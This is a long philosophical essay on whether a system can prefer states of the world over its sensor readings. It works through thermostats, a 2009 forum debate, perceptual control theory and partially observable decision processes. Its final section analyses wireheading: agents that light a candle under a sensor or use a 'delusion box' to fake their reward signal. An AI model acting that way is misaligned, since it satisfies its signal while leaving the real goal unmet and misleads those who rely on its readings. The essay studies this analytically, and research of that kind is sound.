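# Whether preferences about the world require a model of sensor error

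## The claim and the discussion it comes from

A thermostat switches the heating on and off to keep a room near a chosen temperature, but its only access to the room is a temperature sensor. Suppose the room is at 14 °C, the owner has chosen 20 °C, and someone closes a warm hand around the sensor. The sensor's reading climbs past 20 °C, the heating goes off, and the room stays cold. People often describe a thermostat as wanting the room at a certain temperature, but here it is hard to say whether it wanted the room at 20 °C, which it didn't get, or a reading of at least 20 °C, which it did.

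Animals, people and computer programs all act on signals that can be wrong, so we can ask of each, as of a thermostat, whether it has preferences about the world or only about its signals. One answer, from a 2009 online discussion, is that a thermostat prefers only a certain signal, and that nothing can have preferences about the world beyond its signals unless it can model those signals being wrong. The second claim is the *error-model thesis*.

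### Readings, models and misreports

A *sensor reading* is the signal that a sensor sends to the rest of a system, not the condition it is meant to measure. The *world state* is how things are, including the condition of the sensor itself, so it includes both the cold room and the hand. The *set point* is the value with which a controller compares its input. Siemens writes in a user manual that one of its room thermostats acquires the room temperature through a built-in or external sensor and maintains the set point by sending commands to the heating equipment. This description does not distinguish the sensor reading from the room temperature, which does no harm as long as the reading follows the temperature.

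The same manual warns that the displayed temperature may be incorrect after installation, and advises waiting at least an hour while the sensors calibrate. A *misreport* is any case in which the reading indicates one condition while another is true. A hand on the sensor or a poor choice of wall produces one. *Temperature Offset*, a support page for Emerson's Sensi thermostats, says that if the device is in a slightly warm or cold spot, the owner can shift the reading by up to 5 °F in either direction. The thermostat then uses the new number as the actual temperature of the room. The owner has to notice the mismatch, because the thermostat still only compares one number with another.

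The owner does this with a *model*, a structure inside a system that the system uses to predict or infer how things are or will be. If the thermostat hangs above a radiator, the owner can think that the display shows 22 while the room is really at 19. The owner's model has separate values for the reading and the room's temperature, whereas a simple thermostat has the reading but no separate value for the room's temperature.

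These terms let us distinguish two kinds of preference. A *reading preference* ranks outcomes only by the readings the system will receive. A *world preference* can rank one outcome above another even when both give the same readings. Suppose the room is at 20 °C one evening and the sensor reads 20, while on another evening the room is at 14 °C but the warmth of someone's hand keeps the sensor reading 20. A reading preference must rank the two evenings equally, but a world preference may favour the warm room.

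### Three senses of "preference"

All of this leaves open what a preference is, and people use the word in at least three ways.

In the most permissive sense, a preference is a pattern in behaviour, and a system prefers whatever it tends to bring about over some range of circumstances. A thermostat has preferences in this sense, but so does nearly everything. Any machine perfectly maximises a score that assigns 1 to the action it actually performs at a given moment and 0 to every other action open to it. The behavioural sense is useful for prediction but less useful for deciding what a preference concerns, because several descriptions can fit the same behaviour.

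Another use ties preference to *function*, meaning what a part is for, as fixed by the design or selection that produced it. The setting inside a thermostat is there to get rooms to a temperature, because the makers built the device to do that and people buy it for that purpose. In this sense, the thermostat with the warm hand around its sensor has failed, even though nothing inside it detects a failure.

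The most demanding use makes a preference a ranking that a system computes over modelled outcomes. Peter de Blanc (2009), in *The Domain of Your Utility Function*, describes the computation. The system extrapolates the possible futures that could follow from a plan and gives each one a number, its utility. It then averages the numbers, weighting each by the probability of that future:

expected utility of a plan = Σ (probability of a future, given the plan) × (utility of that future)

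A utility function is the rule that assigns the numbers. De Blanc calls it perception-determined if it depends only on the perceptual signals that a mind receives from the world, and gives pleasure minus pain as an example. In the terms above, such a function expresses a reading preference. A function that counts living humans is not perception-determined and expresses a world preference. He defends world preferences as perfectly legitimate, but only for systems that extrapolate futures. A simple thermostat extrapolates nothing, so in this sense it has no preference of either kind.

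What the thermostat wanted depends partly on what "wanted" means. Its function concerns the room, and it has no computed ranking. The behavioural sense is the one people can disagree about while looking at the same device, as they did in 2009.

### The 2009 thread

The argument took place in 2009 on LessWrong, a forum whose users discuss reasoning and decision-making. The site's June index dates *Post Your Utility Function*, by a user called taw, to the 4th and counts 280 comments. The post, which was not about sensors, described taw's attempt to give a point value to each item on a list of wants. Taw's answers were inconsistent, since taw would not give up X for Y or Y for X. Two months later, the numbers looked completely wrong to taw, who wondered whether utility functions were a bad match for human preferences and asked whether anyone else had done better.

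A utility function is a function *f*: *X* → ℝ, from some set *X* to the real numbers, and one commenter asked what *X* should contain. The commenter rejected states of the universe, because a parent may value bringing up a child and not only the child's existence. Whole histories of the universe seemed a better candidate. Someone answered that *X* must in any case come from the map and not the territory, the forum's usual terms for a person's model of the world and the world itself. A user called conchis objected that a person can value friends' actual liking and respect, as opposed to the feeling of having them, and must then accept never knowing for certain how well things are going.

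P.J. Eby, whose practical interest was in helping people change unwanted emotional responses, took the other side and held it through most of the remaining discussion. He argued that when people imagine an outcome, they evaluate an experience, so their preferences concern experience and never the world.

His opponents replied with cases designed to separate the two. In one, a commenter must choose between a sister who lives happily on Mars, with all contact cut off, and a sister who dies while a chatbot without feelings impersonates her in cheerful weekly conversations. Either way, the commenter will forget having chosen. The commenter would choose Mars without hesitation, although choosing the chatbot would lead to more pleasant readings from then on. Eby answered that the thought of choosing the chatbot hurts at the moment of decision, and that this immediate pain explains the choice.

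Another user, Cyan, offered a ranking of four outcomes, from best to worst:

1. My spouse is faithful and I believe it.
2. My spouse cheats and I find out.
3. My spouse cheats and I believe that she never has.
4. My spouse is faithful and I believe that she cheats.

Outcomes 1 and 3 involve the same belief, as do 2 and 4. In both pairs, Cyan prefers the outcome where the belief is true, and a ranking of beliefs alone cannot express that preference. Cyan concluded that a utility function for these preferences would need two arguments, one for reality and one for the map.

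Late in the discussion, a user called loqi asked Eby whether he meant that preferences must logically concern the map, or only that they tend to in practice. Eby said he could imagine exceptions among non-human minds. An AI, for instance, might have preferences based on properties of the world, though these would go back to its programmers' own preferences. He also mentioned a thermostat as a trivial exception, since it shows a "preference" for reality being a certain way. Eby put the word in quotation marks himself, but the concession was still strange because it credited a thermostat with something he had just denied to humans.

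Loqi did not accept the example, replying that sabotaging the sensor makes it clear that the thermostat "prefers" its reading to match its set point, and that plenty of human desires seem to work in much the same way.

Another commenter states the error-model thesis in a separate, short reply to the same remark. The commenter suggests that the thermostat really prefers a certain sensor reading. If so, one might expect it to engage in *wireheading*, which means securing the signal that normally marks success without achieving the success. The commenter says in an aside that it doesn't, because nothing it does will make the sensor alter its own mechanism. The commenter then makes the general claim that only a system that can model its sensors showing X while the situation is actually Y could have "preferences that go beyond the future readings of its sensors". The reply ends by objecting that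 Eby twists language unhelpfully by allowing a thermostat preferences about the world while denying them to a human.

Eby did not defend his exception. In later comments he adopted loqi's description, with credit, and applied it to everyone, saying that a thermostat prefers only that its input match its setting and that humans are no different. He attributed any purpose concerning the room itself to the thermostat's maker. When Vladimir Nesov brought up a burglar alarm that decides by itself when to call the police, Eby asked whether the alarm would still have preferences about reality if its parts had come together by chance.

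By then the two men were using the word "preference" differently, and they partly realised it. When pressed for a definition, Nesov gave one in the computed sense: a preference is an ordering of lotteries over possible worlds, where a lottery is a set of worlds with a probability attached to each. The agent, which is usually part of the world itself, looks for actions that will make the world rank as high as possible, given what it knows. Eby called this definition useful but unrelated to the ordinary, felt meaning of the word. He had been arguing that nature contains only behaviour and that "preference" is a label observers attach to it, though his remarks about makers fit the sense of preference as function. Much of the disagreement over what preferences are about was therefore a disagreement over which of these things a preference is. But not all of it was, because Cyan's ranking raises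 the same difficulty whatever one calls it.

### The argument in premises

The commenter states the error-model thesis and does not argue for it. The following reconstruction supplies the missing steps.

1. To have a world preference is to be able to rank two outcomes differently although both give the same readings.
2. If two outcomes give the same readings but differ in the condition that the sensor measures, then at least one of them contains a misreport. The reading stands for a single condition, and it cannot be right about both.
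3. A system can rank two such outcomes differently only if it can model each of them, with the reading and the condition as separate items.
4. Therefore only a system that can model its sensors misreporting can have world preferences.
5. A thermostat cannot model its sensor misreporting.
6. Therefore a thermostat has no world preferences, and if it prefers anything, it prefers readings.

Step 4, the error-model thesis, appears almost word for word in the comment. Step 6 is close to the comment's opening suggestion about the thermostat. Step 1 is a definition, and steps 2 and 3 are additions necessary for the argument.

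Premise 2 is sound, but it covers only the conditions that a sensor measures. If two outcomes differ in the temperature of an attic with no sensor, every reading may be correct in both.

The argument depends mostly on premise 3, which is far more plausible for some senses of "preference" than for others. If a preference is a computed ranking, something in the computation must differ between the two outcomes, or both will get the same number. That difference might have to include an entry for the sensor reading, or separate entries for a warm room and a cold one might be enough. If a preference is a state with a function, the premise looks false as stated, because a part can have the function of keeping a room warm even if nothing in the device distinguishes a warm room from a warm sensor. Someone who starts from function can therefore reject the thesis without misunderstanding how thermostats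 work.

The comment claims that a thermostat prefers readings and that a model of sensor error is necessary for preferences about the world. It does not claim that such a model is sufficient, though it is easy to misread that way. Its wording, "only" and "could possibly", expresses a necessary condition.

A person can accept some of these claims and reject others. One could agree that a thermostat prefers readings and still think that some other device, also without a model of error, prefers a state of the room. One could also accept that an error model is necessary but deny that a thermostat has preferences at all, which is why step 6 is conditional. Having an error model also does not guarantee that a preference is about the room rather than the reading. A tenant whose landlord pays a rebate whenever the logged temperature stays under 18 °C might put a cold pack on the sensor and turn up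 a private heater. The tenant has a detailed model of the sensor's error, having caused it, but where the log is concerned wants only the reading.

The complaint against Eby needs only the weaker claim, that an error model is necessary. If that is true and a thermostat lacks one, then the thermostat was the wrong exception for him to make. The comment leaves open whether human beings, who have such models, also have preferences about the world.

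## What a thermostat regulates

Loqi based the claim that a thermostat prefers its reading on one experiment, sabotaging the sensor and seeing what happens. Nobody in the thread disputed the result, but it is less clear what this proves, because someone can interfere with the signal at several points between the room and the heater.

### The control loop

A thermostat might have a set point of 20 °C, with a band of half a degree on either side to keep the heater from switching on and off every few seconds.

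1. The air in the room warms or cools the sensor.
2. The sensor sends a voltage down a wire, say a tenth of a volt per degree, so that 2.0 volts stands for 20 °C. This voltage is the sensor reading.
3. A circuit called the comparator receives the voltage and compares it with the set point.
4. If the voltage stands for less than 19.5 °C, the comparator switches the heater on. If it stands for more than 20.5 °C, the comparator switches the heater off. Anywhere in between, the heater stays as it was.
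5. The heater, when on, warms the air in the room, and the loop starts again.

Some made-up but reasonable numbers show how this behaves. Suppose it is 5 °C outdoors, and the heater, if it never stopped, could keep the room 30 degrees warmer than that. Let *T* be the room's temperature, let *h* be 1 when the heater is on and 0 when it is off, and measure time in hours. For a room that gains and loses heat fairly slowly,

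d*T*/d*t* = (5 + 30*h* − *T*) / 10

The room drifts towards 35 °C when the heater is on and towards 5 °C when it is off. The comparator turns the heater on and off so that the temperature swings between 19.5 and 20.5 °C, taking about forty minutes each way. If the outdoor temperature drops to −5 °C, the heater runs for five-sixths of the time instead of half, and the room stays within the same band. The thermostat has no outdoor sensor, so the cold affects the comparator only by making the reading fall faster and rise more slowly.

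### Sabotaging the sensor

Now someone straps a warm pack to the sensor, keeping it at 22 °C. The heater goes off and stays off. After ten hours the room is at about 10.5 °C and still cooling. If an ice pack keeps the sensor at 10 °C instead, the heater never stops, and after ten hours the room is at about 29.5 °C and still warming toward 35 °C.

This proves that the room's temperature affects the heater only through the sensor, but not that the thermostat got what it preferred, because the reading doesn't settle at 20 in either case. With the ice pack, the reading stays at 10 while the heater runs all night. A pack that holds the reading constant breaks the feedback loop, so the thermostat no longer regulates either the room or the reading.

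A milder sabotage makes loqi's point better. If a lamp beside the sensor keeps it three degrees warmer than the air, the reading jumps to 23, the heater goes off, and the room cools until the reading is back in the band. The reading is now *T* + 3 and the thermostat keeps it near 20, so the room settles near 17. It will stay there through a cold spell, because the loop still works. In this case the thermostat keeps the reading, rather than the room's temperature, at the set point.

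### From the sensor to the comparator

The signal can also be replaced in the wire between the sensor and the comparator. Suppose someone cuts the wire and connects the comparator to a power supply that gives a steady 2.0 volts, the value for 20 °C. The sensor may still send 1.4 volts from a room at 14 °C, but the comparator no longer receives it. Because 20 °C lies inside the band, the heater stays in whatever state it was in when the wire was cut. The room warms toward 35 °C if the heater was on or cools toward 5 °C if it was off, while the comparator's input stays exactly at the set point.

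If the warm pack example shows that the thermostat never had a preference about the room, the power supply example shows by the same reasoning that it never had one about the sensor, only about the voltage at the comparator.

The thermostat may not regulate even the comparator's input. If the owner turns the dial down to 17, the input settles at 1.7 volts instead of 2.0, and what stays near zero is the difference between the input and the set point. Eby's later wording, that a thermostat prefers only that its input match its setting, already describes this difference rather than the sensor, perhaps without his having noticed the change. If the heater's switch is jammed, the difference has no effect either. By the same reasoning, the thermostat must then prefer its switch to be in whatever position it is in. No thermostat could fail to satisfy that preference, so it is useless as a description.

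A good reason to stop before the switch is that the comparator's input is the last quantity in the loop that the device checks against a standard, and without a standard there is no success or failure. But this reason supports stopping at the comparator's end of the wire, not the sensor's. The designer's purpose would support stopping at the room itself, for reasons unconnected with sabotage. Defending the sensor in particular would require the claim that the outside world enters the system there. The best-developed version of this idea comes from psychology.

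### Perceptual control theory

William Powers spent decades applying control engineering to living things. The title of his 1973 book, *Behavior: The Control of Perception*, is a fair summary of his theory. People and animals act to keep what they perceive close to some internal standard, and their visible behaviour is whatever movement this requires.

Powers (1993), in *The Dispute Over Control Theory*, starts with engineers' usage, which supports the view that a thermostat regulates the room's temperature. Engineers use "output" for the variable that the customer wants controlled. In household heating, this is the temperature of a room that may be far from the furnace, not the heat that the furnace sends into the ducts. Powers redraws the loop with a line between the system and its environment, and places the sensors and the effectors (the parts that act on the environment) on this line.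 In the new drawing, the controlled quantity is an input to the system, and Powers concludes that a control system "controls its own input, not its output". He says he has only rearranged the engineers' diagram and filled in some details.

The rearrangement does change the description of the lamp. Powers treats the controlled quantity as *proximal*, meaning right next to the sensor. *Distal* causes are further away and affect the system only through proximal ones. An outside influence on the sensor adds to the effect of the system's own actions there, which from inside the system is the same as influencing the controlled quantity. A lamp by the sensor and a frost outdoors are then two disturbances of one quantity, and the thermostat opposes the lamp by letting the room cool and the frost by heating it. In both cases, the sensor correctly measures the temperature around it. The lamp makes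 the reading wrong only if the reading is supposed to represent something further away.

This supports stopping at the sensor only if Powers draws the line in the right place. In an animal, the line follows the edge of the nervous system. *The Study of Living Control Systems*, a later book that uses Powers's diagram, counts an organism's muscles as part of its environment. A thermostat has no nervous system, and Powers concedes that the position of the line means little in engineering. If we drew it around the plastic case, a thermostat with a built-in sensor would have its boundary at the sensor, while one with an external sensor on a long wire would have its boundary where the wire enters the case. Two thermostats that did the same job would then prefer different things because of where the installer put the sensor.

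For people, Powers offers an experiment. In a magazine article written for owners of home computers, Powers (1979), in *The Nature of Robots*, describes a screen with three cursors that drift from side to side. A subject picks one and tries to hold it still for about a minute by moving a handle. The computer works out the position of each cursor, *C*, from the handle's position, *H*, and a slowly changing disturbance, *D*, that the subject cannot see:

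*C*₁ = *D*₁ + *H*  *C*₂ = *D*₂ − *H*  *C*₃ = *D*₃ + *H*

To hold the third cursor at the centre, where *C*₃ = 0, the subject has to keep *H* equal to −*D*₃. People come very close after a little practice. Powers gives a typical correlation of magnitude 0.995 between the handle and the disturbance, which the subject never sees. The correlation between the handle and the cursor, which the subject does see, is about 0.1. A thermostat shows the same pattern over a winter. The heater's running time follows the outdoor temperature, which the thermostat does not sense, while the reading that controls the heater hardly changes.

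Powers then imagines a slowly swinging prism between the screen and the subject's eyes. A subject trying to move the cursor in a regular pattern would keep the pattern regular as seen through the prism, so the cursor on the screen would no longer move regularly. The subject, he writes, "controls the visual image, not the reality". Like the lamp, the prism shifts the input without cutting the loop, so it raises the same difficulty about where to stop. Light forms an image on the retina, and signals from the retina go through further processing. Powers says that many controlled variables cannot be found even on the retina, because the nervous system computes them from the image. His theory puts the goal at the perceptual signal that is compared with the internal standard, which in a thermostat is the comparator's input.

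### The test for the controlled variable

Powers proposed a procedure for finding out what a system controls, which he called the test for the controlled variable. The investigator chooses a variable, predicts how much a disturbance would change it if nothing were controlling it, and then applies the disturbance. If the variable changes about as much as predicted, it fails the test. If it changes much less, the investigator looks for whatever is opposing the disturbance, then finds and blocks the sensor involved. The variable passes only if blocking the sensor ends the control.

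Powers illustrates this with a statue that does not tip over when someone pushes it. Motors wired to a black box tilt its base against each push. An investigator covers a photocell near the statue, but this only turns on the floodlights, and the statue still resists. When the investigator disconnects strain gauges in the base, which measure where the weight bears on it, a push tilts the statue. The investigator began with the statue's angle because that is what people notice, but Powers cautions that the angle may only be related to the variable the system controls.

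Room temperature passes this test. With the heater at a constant half power, the room stays at 20 °C when it is 5 °C outdoors. If the outdoor temperature falls to −5 °C, the room should cool to 10 °C, but with the thermostat working, it stays within half a degree of 20 °C. The heater opposes the cold, the sensor is easy to find, and putting a warm pack on the sensor stops the control. This last step is loqi's sabotage, which counted against the room in the thread. Powers's procedure instead requires the sabotage to spoil the control, because otherwise the sensor would be the wrong one.

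The sensor reading also passes. A lamp should raise it by three degrees, but after a while it returns to 20. The comparator's input passes too. If a small circuit spliced into the wire adds 0.3 volts, the equivalent of three degrees, the input still returns to 2.0 volts. To compare the candidates, one has to watch all of them at once under each disturbance. The table gives the values at which they settle, ignoring the half-degree swings.

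| Disturbance | Room | Sensor reading | Comparator's input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outdoor temperature falls by 10 °C | 20 °C | 20 °C | 20 °C |
| Lamp warms the sensor by 3 °C | 17 °C | 20 °C | 20 °C |
| Circuit in the wire adds 0.3 volts | 17 °C | 17 °C | 20 °C |

If the real controlled variable is the one that holds steady against the most disturbances, it is the comparator's input. The sensor reading comes second and room temperature third, because each has more links between it and the comparator that can be interfered with. But the table gives no reason to treat room temperature as a different kind of thing from the other two. Each stays steady as long as the links between it and the comparator work, and in an ordinary house they work for years.

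### Objections to the theory

Powers admitted in 1993 that his theory was still a minority position after forty years. He said that engineers objected to his unfamiliar diagrams, and behavioural scientists to his departure from traditional ways of interpreting behaviour. Neither objection weakens the test much, because anyone can carry it out without adopting his diagrams or his psychology.

A more serious objection is that many feedback loops lack the parts in Powers's diagram. Steven Byrnes raises it in a LessWrong review of *The Mind in the Wheel*, a series by SlimeMoldTimeMold that explains the whole brain through feedback control. His example is a group of neurons in the hypothalamus that help regulate hunger. A hormone from an empty stomach excites them, while hormones from a full gut and from fat cells inhibit them. Their signals affect an animal's motivation to eat, how much pain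 it tolerates and how much heat its body produces. Byrnes agrees that this is feedback control, but he finds no clear set point, comparator or error signal in it. He is criticizing the series, not Powers, but the point applies to anyone who wants to locate a preference at the comparator's input.

Some old-fashioned thermostats contain a strip made of two metals, which bends as it warms until it breaks an electrical contact. The strip serves as the sensor, the signal and the comparator. One can still ask whether such a thermostat prefers a warm room or a bent strip, but it has no reading separate from the strip to prefer.

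Byrnes also objects that error correction can be used to explain anything. The series holds that pleasure comes from correcting an error signal, and he replies that a joke would then have to correct a shortage of laughter. The test for the controlled variable partly protects Powers from this objection, because a proposed variable fails the test if disturbances have their full predicted effect or if no sensor can be found.

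Another of Byrnes's examples is harder to deal with. He sometimes avoids drinking water so that he will not need the toilet later. His bladder is comfortable when he makes that choice, so a loop that responds only to present errors would not produce it. Powers's theory includes higher-level loops that adjust the set points of lower ones, and a defender could look for one that explains the choice. That loop would have to respond to a predicted state of the bladder, which no sensor detects yet. A simple thermostat makes no predictions, so the example does not affect the analysis of the thermostat, but it is a reason not to extend that analysis to people without further argument.

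### Why a thermostat does not wirehead

Warming a sensor takes far less energy than warming a house, but a thermostat cannot warm only its sensor, as the commenter who stated the error-model thesis pointed out. The reading is *T* + *m*, where *m* is the size of the misreport, zero in normal use and 3 with the lamp. The thermostat can only set *h*, which affects *T* but not *m*, so it can raise the reading only by warming the room. While *m* is zero, the reading equals the room temperature, and the switching rule that is best for one is best for the other. "It prefers a reading of 20" and "it prefers a room at 20 °C" then predict the same behaviour at every moment, so even years of records from normal use would not be evidence for one over the other. The absence of wireheading is no evidence that the thermostat prefers the room, because it has no way to wirehead.

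An engineer could let the thermostat alter its own reading by adding a second switch that controls a tiny heating element taped to the sensor. It should then use different switches under the two descriptions. But the thermostat has no rule for choosing between switches, so the engineer would have to supply one, and the result would reveal more about the new rule than about what the old device preferred. Agents that can already choose to alter their own sensors are a much harder case.

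The remaining case is the lamp, which does make *m* differ from zero. Describing the thermostat as regulating its reading has an advantage here, because this predicts what the heater will do with or without a lamp. Describing it as regulating the room's temperature requires the extra claim that the lamp has made the thermostat misread the room. Describing it as regulating the comparator's input has an even greater advantage, because this also covers tampering with the wire.

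The extra claim has some intuitive support. Powers describes a boiler attendant whose supervisor tells him to watch a gauge and keep the steam pressure at 300 pounds per square inch. Suppose the gauge sticks at 320. The attendant keeps turning the burner down because the needle does not move, and the real pressure falls. He behaves just like the thermostat with the warm pack, yet most people would say that he wanted the right pressure and had a faulty gauge, not that he only wanted the needle to point at 300. He can think of the pressure and the needle separately, and the thermostat cannot. On the error-model thesis that difference is decisive, but the sabotage test cannot show that it is, because the attendant and the thermostat respond to sabotage in the same way.

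## The exact condition for a preference to go beyond readings

If the boiler attendant and the thermostat have different preferences, the difference must lie in the outcomes each can represent or in what each would choose given more options. This difference is easy to state using computer scientists' standard mathematical description of an agent that acts on imperfect signals.

### States and readings

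*Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) introduces the *partially observable Markov decision process* with the example of a robot in a large office building. The robot sometimes moves too far or not at all, and sometimes mistakes a corridor for a corner. The model of its task specifies the possible states of the world, the actions available to the agent, the probability that each action turns one state into another, the observations that may follow, and a reward for each action in each state. The agent never observes the state directly and must estimate it from its past actions and observations.

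For example, let *T* be the temperature of a heated room, either 15 or 20 °C, and let *B* be the sensor's bias, the number of degrees by which it reads too high, either 0 or 5. The set of states *S* contains all four pairs (*T*, *B*). The reading map *f* gives the reading in each state, *f*(*T*, *B*) = *T* + *B*. A utility *u* gives each state a number. The table shows two possible utilities, one that gives 1 to states where the temperature is 20 and one that gives 1 to states where the reading is 20.

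| *T* | *B* | Reading | Utility on temperature | Utility on reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0 | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| 15 | 5 | 20 | 0 | 1 |
| 20 | 0 | 20 | 1 | 1 |
| 20 | 5 | 25 | 1 | 0 |

Kaelbling and colleagues allow one state to produce any of several observations, each with its own probability. Here *f* can give a single reading for each state because the state includes the sensor's condition and would include any random error. *Verification and External Parameter Inference for Stochastic World Models* (2025) also uses a map from states to observations, but requires that two states with the same observation offer the same actions. Otherwise, an agent could tell the states apart by checking which actions are available.

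### The condition

A utility *u* on *S* expresses a mere reading preference exactly when some function *v* on readings satisfies

*u*(*s*) = *v*(*f*(*s*)) for every state *s* in *S*

If there is such a *v*, two states with the same reading must have the same utility. Conversely, if states with the same reading always have the same utility, we can define *v* of that reading as their shared utility. So *u* expresses a world preference exactly when *S* contains two states with the same reading and different utilities. In the table, the utility on temperature meets this condition because the two middle rows both have a reading of 20, but one room is cold and the other is warm. Cyan's ranking of the four marital outcomes also meets it if we treat what the husband or wife ends up believing as the reading.

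Whether a utility meets the condition depends on the set of modelled states, *S*. If no two states in *S* had the same reading, every utility on *S* would express a reading preference, whatever its designer intended.

A version of this condition exists in computer science. *Qualitative Analysis of Partially-observable Markov Decision Processes* (Chatterjee, Doyen and Henzinger, 2009) treats a goal as the set of histories in which the agent succeeds. It calls a goal *visible* if, whenever one history achieves it, every other history with the same observations does too. This is the condition above for a utility that is 1 for success and 0 for failure. *Randomness for Free* (2010) uses the same term for certain goals in games, when the numbers that define success are assigned to a player's observations instead of to the underlying states.

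In these papers, Chatterjee and colleagues study how hard it is to decide whether any strategy achieves a goal with certainty, or at least with some chance, not what preferences are about. Whether the goal is visible makes little difference to their question. Their hardness results use only visible goals, and their algorithms cover all the goals they study.

Researchers who use these decision processes often simply choose one kind of utility. *Learning in Observable POMDPs, without Computationally Intractable Oracles* (2022) makes the reward a function of the observation, so the agent has a reading preference by definition. *Sublinear Regret for Learning POMDPs* (2021) makes it a function of the hidden state and the action, so the agent does not know what reward it has earned. In the 2009 thread, conchis accepted this kind of ignorance as a consequence of valuing friends' actual respect.

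### Preferences over histories

Many preferences concern a stretch of time rather than a single moment. A history is a sequence of states and actions, and applying *f* to each state gives the sequence of readings. The condition stays the same except that *u* now scores whole histories and *v* scores whole sequences of readings.

A reading preference over histories can penalize most sabotage of the sensor. Suppose the sensor reads 15 and then, one second later, 20. Rooms do not warm up that fast, so something hot is probably near the sensor. A utility could give 1 to a reading of 20 only if the reading has never jumped. This is still a reading preference because it depends only on readings, and someone who warmed the sensor slowly enough could satisfy it in a cold room.

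Past readings can also help an agent estimate a state without ever determining it with certainty. Kaelbling and colleagues give an example with four squares in a row. The third is a goal that the agent recognises on arrival, and the other three look alike. The agent is equally likely to start in any of these three. Each time it tries to move east, it has a 0.9 chance of going east and a 0.1 chance of going west, but it stays put if it hits the wall at either end. If it doesn't see the goal after one move, the probabilities for the first, second and fourth squares are 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45. If it still hasn't seen the goal after a second move, they are about 0.10, 0.16 and 0.74. The agent can then be fairly confident that it is in the fourth square, but it could have the same record in the first. A utility that favours ending in the fourth square over ending in the first is therefore a world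 preference even over histories.

### A candle under the sensor

Suppose the room is at 15 °C and the sensor has no bias. An agent can turn on the heating, which brings the room to 20 °C with probability 0.9 and otherwise leaves it at 15. It can instead put a lit candle under the sensor, which raises *B* from 0 to 5 and leaves the room cold, so that the reading is certain to be 20. The expected utilities are:

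- With the utility on temperature, heating scores 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9 and the candle scores 0.
- With the utility on the reading, heating scores 0.9 and the candle scores 1.

An agent that maximises the utility over temperature turns on the heating, and one that maximises the utility over the reading lights the candle. Both have *B* in their model, so the second agent is like the tenant who put a cold pack on the sensor to earn a rebate.

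*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) describes a "delusion box", which alters every observation before the agent receives it, using a program the agent writes. Ring and Orseau argue that an agent seeking a reward signal will use the box, as will one whose goal is "based on the observations only".

*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) divides a state into an inner state and a self-delusion, much as the pair (*T*, *B*) does. The self-delusion is the agent's own alteration of its reward signal. For a chess-playing agent, a utility of 1 for won positions and −1 for lost ones depends only on the inner state. A utility defined on the reward signal also depends on the self-delusion, so the agent can maximize it by fixing the signal at 1, whatever the position on the board.

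Without *B*, the agent's model has only two states, *T* = 15 and *T* = 20, and the agent expects the reading to equal *T*. When it tries the candle, the reading is 20, so it can only record that the candle led to *T* = 20. It then expects a utility of 0.9 from heating and 1 from the candle, so it lights the candle. Its utility is still 1 for a temperature of 20, and the programmer could truthfully point to the line of code that scores temperature, but the room would stay cold while the candle burned.

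This depends on the model having to fit the readings. If a programmer fixed in advance that candles never warm rooms, the agent would expect a reading of 15 from the candle and choose the heating. Whenever someone else lit a candle and the reading was 20, the agent would be unable to explain it. If it could revise the model to fit its readings, it would end up treating the candle as a heater.

Kaelbling and colleagues raise a similar worry about their own method. Their agent scores a belief by averaging the rewards of the possible states, weighted by the probability it gives each one, so it "appears to be rewarded for merely believing that it is in good states". They answer that the agent computes its beliefs from a correct model, so the probabilities are the true ones and the average is the true expected reward. This answer doesn't apply to an agent without *B*, which gives *T* = 20 a probability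 of 1 after lighting the candle, when the true probability is 0.

*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that errors in an agent's model cause errors in any utility computed from that model. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* gives the example of someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and tries to dry their hair with it. Nobody would conclude that this person wanted to be shot, so acting on a bad model does not prove that a preference is not about the world.

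It is hard to say that the agent with the candle wants a warm room and is mistaken about candles, because its model has no state in which the room is cold and the reading is 20. The person with the pistol, by contrast, can imagine holding either object and prefers one outcome to the other. On the agent's two states, the utility on temperature and the utility on the reading are the same function. The formal condition classifies this as a reading preference, but only because the two preferences cannot be distinguished in the model. If an engineer later added *B*, someone would have to decide how to score a cold room with a reading of 20, because the old utility would not determine the score.

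### When choices cannot separate the two

World preferences and reading preferences often lead to the same choices. A standard identity about averages shows when:

E[*u*(*S*)] = E[ E[*u*(*S*) | reading] ]

Here *S* stands for the uncertain state that results from an action, and E for an average weighted by probability. The inner average, written *v*(reading), is the expected utility of the state given the reading. If *v* is the same function whatever the agent does, then an agent that values readings by *v* and an agent that values states by *u* agree on the score of every action, so they always make the same choices.

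Suppose the room has a gas heater and an electric one. Whichever the agent uses, a reading of 20 means a warm room with probability 0.8, and a reading of 15 always means a cold one. Then *v*(20) = 0.8 and *v*(15) = 0. If the gas heater produces a reading of 20 nine times in ten and the electric heater five times in ten, the gas heater scores 0.72 and the electric heater 0.40 on either utility. A reading of 20 is wrong one time in five, but neither agent can change that rate, so their choices do not reveal which preference they have. The ordinary thermostat is the special case in which nothing it does can make the reading differ from the temperature.

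The candle changes this. After heating, a reading of 20 means a warm room, but after the candle it means a cold one, so no single *v*(20) can be right for both. In fact, no utility on readings can copy the choices of the agent that cares about temperature. Add the option of doing nothing, which leaves both the room and the reading at 15. The agent that cares about temperature ranks heating above doing nothing and also above the candle. Let *x* be the utility of a reading of 20 and *y* that of a reading of 15. Copying these choices would require both

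0.9*x* + 0.1*y* > *y*, which means that *x* > *y*

0.9*x* + 0.1*y* > *x*, which means that *y* > *x*

These cannot both be true, so three options are enough to expose a preference that no ranking of readings can explain.

This proof assumes that the agent's own actions do not count as readings. If the agent keeps a record of what it did as well as what it observed, a utility on such records can give 1 to a reading of 20 after heating and 0 to the same reading after lighting a candle. The method works for any utility on states: score each record by the average utility of the histories that could have produced it. Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, computes utility in this way:

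*u*(*h*) = Σ *P*(*z* | *h*, *q*) × *u*(*h*, *z*)

In this formula, *h* is the record, *q* is the agent's learned model, and the sum runs over every possible history *z* of the model's internal states. Hibbard insists that the record include actions, because otherwise the agent could not account for having blocked its own observations.

Someone who claims that an agent cares only about its record can therefore match any choice that a world preference produces, but they have to work out the scores from a model in which candles leave rooms cold. The resulting utility depends on more than the readings, so it is not a reading preference as defined here. However, if a preference is only a pattern in behaviour, whether an agent has a world preference can depend on whether we count its memory of its actions among its readings.

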